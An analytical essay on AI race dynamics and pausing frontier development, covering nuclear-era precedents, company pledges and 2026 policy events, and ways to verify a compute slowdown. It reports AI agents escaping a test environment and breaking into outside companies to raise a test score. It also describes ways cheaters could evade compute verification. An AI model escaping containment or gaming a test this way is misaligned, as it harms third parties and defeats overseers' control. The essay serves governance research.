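Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments were the only buyers of battleships and bombs. Private shipyards built many of the warships but had to stop when navies cancelled their orders. AI companies have their own customers and investors, so a government that agreed to limits would have to impose them on firms that do not depend on its orders. But commercial development makes the debate more public. In 1949 even George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had, and Truman decided on the hydrogen bomb before any public debate could begin. A proposal like Fermi and Rabi's would be harder to overlook today, although the most advanced AI models may still be secret.

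None of these weapons could escape its owner's control by acting on its own. The closest parallel is from 1942, when Teller's first rough equations suggested that a hydrogen bomb might ignite light elements in the earth's crust, a disaster that would not have spared the country that set it off. By that summer, better calculations had shown that such a bomb need not have this effect. If they had confirmed the danger, each government would have had its own reason not to test. Nobody has a calculation that could settle the matter for AI. If leaders come to believe the danger is real, AI may be closer to a trust dilemma than nuclear weapons were, which would make the nuclear record too pessimistic a guide. But warnings may not convince them. The committee's majority warned Truman's government that the hydrogen bomb threatened the future of the human race, but lost the argument.

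The first test of a hydrogen bomb was also a clear event that other countries could detect from far away. AI improves with every new model, and no single training run clearly marks the point at which it becomes dangerous. AI may also be easier to steal. Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still needed years to build the reactors and factories. Someone who copies the files of a trained AI model can run it at once if they have enough suitable chips.

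The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, and the United States neither dominated the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb. American leaders had few bombs at first and decided against preventive war. This history is some evidence against the view that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. But an atomic bomb does not help its owner design better bombs, so the comparison does not cover AI that rapidly improves itself.

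### What foresight changed

In all four cases, experts described the weapon correctly years in advance. Governments were much worse at judging their rivals' progress, and their mistakes in either direction usually sped up the race. Overestimates led the United States to race against a German bomb and a Soviet missile force that did not exist. An underestimate made the Soviet atomic test of 1949 a shock, and the call for an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb followed within weeks. Only Germany's belief that a bomb was too far off to matter held a programme back. For AI, this makes reliable knowledge of rivals' progress at least as important as a good forecast of the technology.

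The two agreements that worked, on battleships and missile defences, limited weapons that already existed and that each side could count from outside. Proposals made before the first test led nowhere. They are weak evidence for late agreement, because Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's approach and nobody put Fermi and Rabi's pledge to the Soviet Union, so it is unknown whether the Soviet Union would have accepted either. These cases also all involve weapons that states built, which leaves out those they gave up in advance. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any state had put one there, and a 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them. Those weapons promised much less advantage than a hydrogen bomb did, so the size of the advantage seems to matter more than how early the parties negotiate.

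The best opportunities for early restraint were probably in 1949, for the hydrogen bomb, and before August 1968, for multiple warheads. In both cases, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had yet tested the weapon, and each could have seen the other break a ban on testing. A country that kept to the ban could also have survived being behind for a while if the other broke it. An AI agreement will lack this safeguard if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage within months.

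| Case | Who foresaw it and how far ahead | How sure they were | First proposals for restraint | How to check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnoughts | Naval designers, about 3 years | Confident | After the first ship | Watching shipyards; notice of new ships | Race until 1914; limits from 1922 to 1936 |
| German atomic bomb | Allied physicists, from 1939 | Unsure, but afraid to wait | 1939: stop publishing | No method | Germany largely gave up in 1942; the United States built a bomb |
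| Atomic bomb | Physicists, about 6 years | Unsure at first, fairly confident by 1944 | 1944–45, before the first test; detailed plan in 1946 | International ownership of mines and plants | No agreement; Soviet test in 1949 |
| Hydrogen bomb | Physicists, about 10 years | Better than even odds in 1949; doubtful in 1950 | 1949 and 1952, before the first test | Detecting tests from outside | No offer to Moscow; American test in 1952, Soviet tests in 1953 and 1955 |
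| Soviet missile lead | American intelligence, from 1957 | Confident of a large force, divided over its size | January 1957, before the first successful test | International inspection of tests | 4 launchers in mid-1961, against a forecast of 140–200 |
| Multiple warheads | American engineers, about 5 years | Confident | Formal offers in 1970, after the first test | On-site inspectors (American offer); no inspectors (Soviet offer) | Both sides deployed them; the 1972 agreements limited defences and launchers |

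## Slowing down among AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI systems race for much the same reasons as states, but governments can stop them, as the Trump administration did in summer 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the way California applies the law to influence AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

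Unlike hostile states, AI companies also share people and owners. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders had all worked at OpenAI, and Nvidia and Microsoft have invested in both companies. An investor who owns part of two rivals gains little when one takes customers from the other and would lose from a disaster at either. Shared ownership should therefore lower what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Recruitment can also spread good practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. When several recruits did so, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit.

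Competition law, however, makes it hard for companies to agree on a slowdown. It generally treats an agreement between rivals to hold back output as a cartel, and good motives are a weak defence. In 1978 a society of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that the ban protected the public because price competition led to unsafe work. The court rejected the defence and said such arguments were a matter for Congress. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Regulators could see a pact not to train stronger models before a certain date as a similar agreement.

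A company may still slow down alone and hope that others follow. Rivals can more safely agree on how to test their models than on a speed limit, which would probably require an exemption from Congress or a government-run scheme. In his September essay, Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

### Early promises

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The Charter suggests a better than even chance that the other project will succeed within two years as the trigger. A rival that believes this promise has less reason to fear OpenAI. But OpenAI kept the right to judge which projects were careful enough, and the clause works best if there is one clear leader. By autumn 2026, several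 companies were close together and expected to automate AI research soon, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing hard.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading company paused, and one signatory, Elon Musk, founded the AI company xAI that same year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and is one of the few people able to slow a leading AI company, still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks an extra year or two now would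 greatly reduce the risk, which is the argument for pausing late.

Companies also made milder promises to the American government. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), 15 companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments covered matters such as testing before release and did not limit the speed of development.

Some companies' safety policies named conditions for stopping. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic sorted models by level of danger and promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous faster than it could build the safeguards for their level. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if it considered itself the leader of the race and also saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It argued that if careful developers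 stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Unlike the old promise, the new one depends on what rivals do. That is a reasonable response to a trust dilemma, but it makes the promise harder to check. Companies keep their best models private for a time, so a company can always say it isn't sure it leads.

OpenAI pledged that if a model reached a "critical" level of risk, the company would halt development until it had better safeguards. In 2025 it added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

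### What companies asked for in 2026

As companies came to expect automated AI research, they began to ask for outside help. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By then its models were writing more than 80% of its code. Anthropic wanted the option of a pause, though Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described Anthropic's report as a call to slow down or stop. The article also noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The timing is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because by warning that AI may soon improve itself, Anthropic advertises its product but also tells investors that governments may need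 to restrict it.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought OpenAI might have reached its own "critical" threshold, but OpenAI did not confirm this at the time.

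A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its website soon listed 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. The number later passed 1,300, according to the think tank IFP. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

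The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to wanted only the ability to slow down later, not a pause.

Still, the statement may have changed what rivals believed about each other. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. In the earlier example, two rivals raced by mistake because each underestimated the other's fear of disaster. Rivals are less likely to make that mistake when they can see the other side's chief scientist on a public list of signatories.

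The signatories also wrote that the world lacked the tools to pace progress everywhere at once. But the AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies pace their progress with almost no preparation. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start. The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 support the narrower point that the government can delay a release. Slowing down research inside a company is harder, because officials would have to know what the company was doing.

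In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in the essay "An Alien Mind" that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep growing responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* shows how little OpenAI's conduct matched this warning. Three days before the essay, the company had released GPT-6 Astra as a "generational leap", and on the same day as the essay it announced that it had built an automated research intern. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%.

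Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, and the Hugging Face attack showed how a group of agents could pursue a goal that nobody had set them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, similar agents might be able to take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

- every leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents;
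- companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments, would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress;
- democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman, Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported the plan within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to the commentator Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026).

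### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, since "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

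- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of this limits how fast they develop AI. The accord creates no legal duties, and Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no means of enforcement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed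 the accord as a path to self-regulation but thought it left questions open. Amodei told reporters it was "a start". He later wrote that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, but an auditor who checks a company's controls may have much less access than an employee.

In early December the companies added deadlines. By the end of the month each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet all of its deadlines without delaying a model.

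Lawsuits may restrain companies more. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic warned investors that it might face large and unpredictable claims. Liability makes a company pay for harm to outsiders, which it might otherwise ignore when it decides how fast to develop AI. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability deters moderate accidents better than catastrophes.

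### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, soon after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five principles:

- a company must assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents;
- the government or licensed outsiders must test models, and may block both releases and internal training;
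- outside evaluators must work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do;
- a company must wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one;
- above certain levels of capability, a company may not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

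The waiting period is meant to draw a line between AI writing routine code for new models, which is already common, and what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, which he thinks no company should attempt. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to make future models more capable. During that time, it may still use the model for safety and security work.

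Suppose a company needs 90 days to develop its next model with help from its newest one, and works half as fast with the previous model. If it waits 14 days before using the newest model, it does only seven days' worth of work in that time, so it loses seven days. If AI speeds up research until a new generation takes only 30 days, the same wait matters more because it is a larger share of the development time.

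| Waiting period | Time for a 90-day generation | Time for a 30-day generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 30 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 60 days |

In the last column, the previous model finishes the job before a wait of 60 or 90 days is over, so a longer wait has no further effect. The wait also limits how often a new model can help build its successor, to 26 times a year with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90. A 14-day wait is therefore a very weak limit at today's pace and would become a significant limit only if generations followed each other within weeks.

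A company could also get around the rule by improving its models in many small steps, so that no single step counted as making them significantly more capable. Safety research can make models more useful too, so it may be hard to say which work has to wait under the rule.

Anthropic sacrificed more with its other measures. It delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Through this extra work, it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.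 Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

### Too small, or too convenient

The statistician Olle Häggström objects that these steps are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI escapes human control after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would then delay this by 84 days, even if nothing happened during them. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

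By the same calculation, the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would gain 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he hoped for in September. But Häggström mainly objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. His side of the debate is called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and the blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it.

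The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the gap between a 14-day wait and one of 60 to 90 days to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei replies that Anthropic may lengthen the wait and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. He adds that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a company that stopped alone would delay dangerous AI by a few months at most, unless its example persuaded governments or rivals to act. Whether it would is uncertain, though Häggström's side can fairly answer that nobody has tried stopping alone. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports a lone slowdown mainly when the danger is very high, as many of Anthropic's critics believe it is.

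In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that an industry cannot police itself, least of all under rules its leader has drafted. Bank supervisors have power because they are there by law and banks that disobey them are fined, whereas evaluators working in Anthropic's offices at its invitation have no such power. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron until Enron collapsed in scandal.

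The November essay partly answers him, since Amodei now wants a law that would let testers block a training run. METR also showed some independence when it contradicted Anthropic's own risk report. But Anthropic could redact METR's evidence, and it can end the arrangement whenever it likes until Congress passes such a law.

Karpf adds that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which he considers the leader of the race. A company worth a trillion dollars can more easily afford audits and embedded evaluators, and a slowdown can preserve the companies' ranking. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which could raise concerns under competition law. But if Amodei's proposed law compares each new model with the best in the industry, its waiting period would hold back the leader while companies that were only catching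 up could continue. It would also exempt companies far from the frontier. Protection of incumbents is therefore a stronger argument against a private agreement or a costly licence than against the waiting period.

The Trump administration's main objection is China. Axios quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States can restrain China in other ways, chiefly through export controls on chips, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He puts the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In the example above, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays each 90-day generation by 30 to 45 days, so a six-month lead would last four to six generations even if Chinese developers lost no time. They would probably slow down somewhat too, because followers learn from the leader's ideas.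 The lead is therefore long enough for a waiting period, but too short for an open-ended American pause without talks between the two governments.

### How fast companies kept releasing models

The calls for pacing did not visibly slow releases in autumn 2026. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's first essay. Google, whose senior researchers had also signed the July statement, released its fourth model in seven weeks on 18 November.

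The autumn releases are weaker evidence of bad faith than they seem, because they mostly reflect decisions made before the September essays. A company decides to train a model months before the public sees it. A slowdown in releases would not prove restraint either, because a company could stop selling its new models and still use them for research. That would reduce misuse by outsiders, but self-improvement would continue where rivals can't see it. Of Anthropic's measures, only the delay to pretraining and the 14-day wait concern the speed of development.

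OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. Altman supports pacing, and OpenAI paused some development after the Hugging Face attack. He also said the company would delay its stock market debut until it could "make confident safety decisions". Yet on the day it signed the accord, OpenAI launched a set of products meant to make AI more independent. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the attack. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. This behavior is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would ask for limits on everyone but race until they arrived. It is also consistent with a company that wanted to look responsible by asking for limits and expected the government to refuse to impose them.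 OpenAI's position on binding audits is a better test of which explanation is right than its statements on pacing, because outside audits would make it easier to hold every company to the same limits.

Anthropic's delay is a costlier signal, though investors did not seem to mind. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have expected a six-week delay to matter little, or been relieved that an accident had not caused it. Anthropic will have to decide whether to start training in January, when the first internal standards under the accord are also due.

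## How a slowdown could be verified

In Amodei's plan, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones only as far as they could check compliance. How far they can coordinate depends mainly on three lengths of time. The breakout time is how long a side that breaks an agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. The detection lag is how long the other side takes to discover the breach, and the response time is how long it then needs to stop the cheater or catch up. An agreement can hold if the detection lag and the response time together are shorter than the breakout time. If they are longer, the cheater reaches the capability before the other side can stop it or catch up.

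### Why the same inspectors can become too slow

Suppose inspectors need four months to discover a secret training run and governments need two more to shut it down. If the run takes 24 months, they have 18 months to spare. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. If the compute required falls threefold a year, and the length of the run falls in proportion, a state that starts cheating a year later needs only eight months. After about 15 months of such progress, a new run would finish before inspectors and governments could stop it, even if they acted as quickly as before. If the compute required falls tenfold a year, this happens after about seven months.

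A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a state that had to build one first would give its rivals plenty of warning. A state that already has one could move much faster. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares treaty proposals that limit the size of training runs, and the highest limit among them is 10²⁷ operations. The largest known data centre, in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit. Running at 40% of the chips' rated speed, it could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 19 days. If a government with such a site threw out the inspectors, everyone would notice at once but would have less than three weeks to respond before a training run could reach that limit.

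*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers the drastic step of dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to break out. The draft treaty instead keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and relies on good verification and a firm will to enforce the rules.

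### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspectors can detect violations sooner by looking more closely, but they then also see things the agreement doesn't cover. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side could use what it learns to attack or out-arm that state. If the least inspection that would reassure one side would reveal more than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach an agreement.

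Faster technology makes this worse, as a small example shows. Suppose a state is thinking of arming in secret. It values punishment at 0, the agreement at 2 and success in arming at 6, and each attempt reduces its payoff by 0.1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the state does better to comply as long as inspectors would catch at least 17% of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 30%, they would have to catch at least 79%. If the state could safely accept inspections that catch up to half of failed attempts, but no more, it could sign in the first case but not in the second. Rapid AI progress moves states towards the second case, because a secret project is more likely to succeed before anyone notices it.

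In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a side was complying, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect inspections, the inspecting side would be no worse off than without an agreement, when its rival would arm anyway, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. This may be too optimistic for a pause in AI, because a developer that has stopped needs time to start again, and a fast cheater could leave it further behind than an open race would have.

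The trade-off contributed to the Iraq war of 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspectors therefore never saw enough to reassure Washington. The naval treaty of 1922 and most American-Soviet arms agreements avoided the problem because they covered only weapons that each side could observe from outside.

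Companies own most AI data centres, so inspectors would see fewer military secrets there than at a missile base. But the trained models stored there are worth stealing, and an inspector might copy one. New technology doesn't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make monitoring easier but also make espionage more effective. Inspectors need methods that let them answer one question while learning little else.

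### Counting and locating chips

A count of AI chips can start at the factories. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the specialised memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these few plants could record each new chip and follow it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain feasible for some years, because a secret factory for frontier chips would currently be too large and complex to build.

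Chips already on the market are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but roughly a million might remain untraced. They also can't tell where a chip is from its owner's name alone.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to check where chips are that the United States could introduce within about a year. In one, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The check is cheap and reveals almost nothing else about the owner, but it works only once the chip is installed and switched on. Inspectors could also demand at short notice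 that a buyer send back a few chips picked at random, which would expose a buyer who had secretly sold them. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as highly effective, and checks of export paperwork, which people can forge, as the least effective.

These methods were designed to catch companies that evade American export controls. A great power has far better means of deception than a company, and if it makes its own chips, it can leave out the feature that responds to the server. Even a perfect register of chip locations would not show what the chips are doing.

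### Finding data centres

Inspectors can already visit a declared data centre, check serial numbers against the records and test whether the machines run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Cheaters can also prepare for them. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a 2026 US indictment alleges that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers.

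Undeclared data centres are the bigger problem. Satellites can usually spot a site that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because it needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but none of the smaller ones.

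How much this matters depends on the size of training run the agreement forbids. The times below assume the chips run at 40% of their rated speed.

| Hidden cluster, in H100s | How easy it is to find, if nobody disguises it | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Fairly easy | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Hard | 29 days | 8 years |
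| 100 | Nearly impossible | 9.5 months | 79 years |

If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, satellites can find most of the clusters large enough to exceed it within a year. *An International Agreement* proposes a limit of 10²⁴, which is much harder to enforce because a few hundred chips could exceed it in months. The draft would therefore ban keeping more than 16 H100s in one place outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the limit, but inspectors have no reliable way to find every cluster slightly larger than that.

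A determined government would disguise its site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think a cluster of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Their figures come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding such clusters.

Electricity records help somewhat, because data centres draw roughly the same power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. A steady load of 10 megawatts is therefore only a reason to investigate further, and a load of 100 kilowatts looks like that of millions of ordinary businesses. Utilities in the rival country would also have to hand over the records, and a government hiding a data centre could tell them not to.

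### Checking what the chips compute

Power meters are more useful inside a declared data centre, where inspectors can compare the electricity the chips use with what the declared work should require. But the comparison misses small discrepancies. If it has an error of 1%, 10,000 of a data centre's million chips could do undeclared work without causing a noticeable discrepancy. According to the table above, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under ten months.

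Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose combining the meters with records of training runs. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model at regular intervals, together with the code and data, and gives the inspectors a hash of each file. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so the developer can't alter its records later without being detected. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, so the hashes don't reveal the developer's secrets.

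The inspectors later pick some of the intervals between snapshots at random, rerun that training on computers both sides trust, and check whether each snapshot leads to the next. If the developer has falsified 5% of the intervals, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An honest rerun can differ slightly from the original because large clusters don't always add numbers in the same order, so the inspectors have to tolerate small differences without leaving room for fraud. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes detecting code and data designed to fool such tests.

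These checks can prove how a developer trained a declared model, but not that it trained no others. To show that, the parties have to account for all the computing time at the site. The meters are one way to do this. Devices that tap the cables between chips could give a more exact account, and engineers could fit some versions to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring at a simpler point, the link between the data centre and the outside world. A device there hashes and timestamps all traffic in or out. If inspectors ask, the operator must later show that its declared work matches this traffic, so the inspectors don't have to trust the chips inside.

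Chips could also provide evidence of how they are used. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, which could log the chip's activity. Confidential computing lets inspectors test a model without seeing it or revealing the test to the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute has already tried a version of this with Anthropic. The result can be just pass or fail, so rivals would learn whether each was keeping its promise, but not who was ahead. However, Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions of these features, and a state would have to trust the companies that supplied the chips.

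Secure chips would also need time to displace the old ones. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If this continued and every new chip had the security features from tomorrow, chips without them would still supply roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power after one year and 16% after two. The number of old chips would hardly have changed, and *An International Agreement* argues that the risk comes from the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share.

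If no better method is ready, operators can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats this as a last resort because it would also stop people from using existing AI. But switching chips off needs almost no new technology, so it could make a short pause verifiable while engineers finish the other methods.

### Whistleblowers and spies

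Anyone working on a secret project might reveal it. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but say their success depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal those people are. If each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting a breach in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is about 99% for a project with 500 insiders and about 10% for one with ten.

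Governments can encourage insiders to report secret AI projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering whistleblowers and their families asylum, along with rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Interviews with researchers may also reveal inconsistencies, although lie detectors are too unreliable to settle a case. But as AI systems do more of the work, a secret project will need fewer insiders, so relying on them may become less effective as the danger grows.

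Intelligence agencies can search for every kind of breach without the other side's permission. But a government that accuses a rival based on a spy's report may be unable to show other countries the evidence, and the rival may regard the spying itself as hostile.

### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to check that declared work is what the developer says it is, that this work follows the rules, that declared data centres do nothing else, and that no undeclared ones exist. A careful cheater will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch 95% of breaches at declared sites but only 40% of hidden sites, a cheater who builds a hidden site has a 60% chance of going undetected, and more cameras at declared sites would not reduce that chance.

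Several methods used for the same task can make up for each other's weaknesses. If three methods each have a 60% chance of catching a breach and fail independently, together they have a 94% chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification: secure chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering.

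| Method | What it can show | What it misses | When states could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing a chip's replies | The greatest distance at which a working chip can be | What the chip is doing | In about a year |
| Visits to data centres | Which chips are there | Undeclared sites; most of what the chips do | Now |
| Satellites and electricity records | Large undeclared sites | Small or disguised sites | Now, if utilities cooperate on records |
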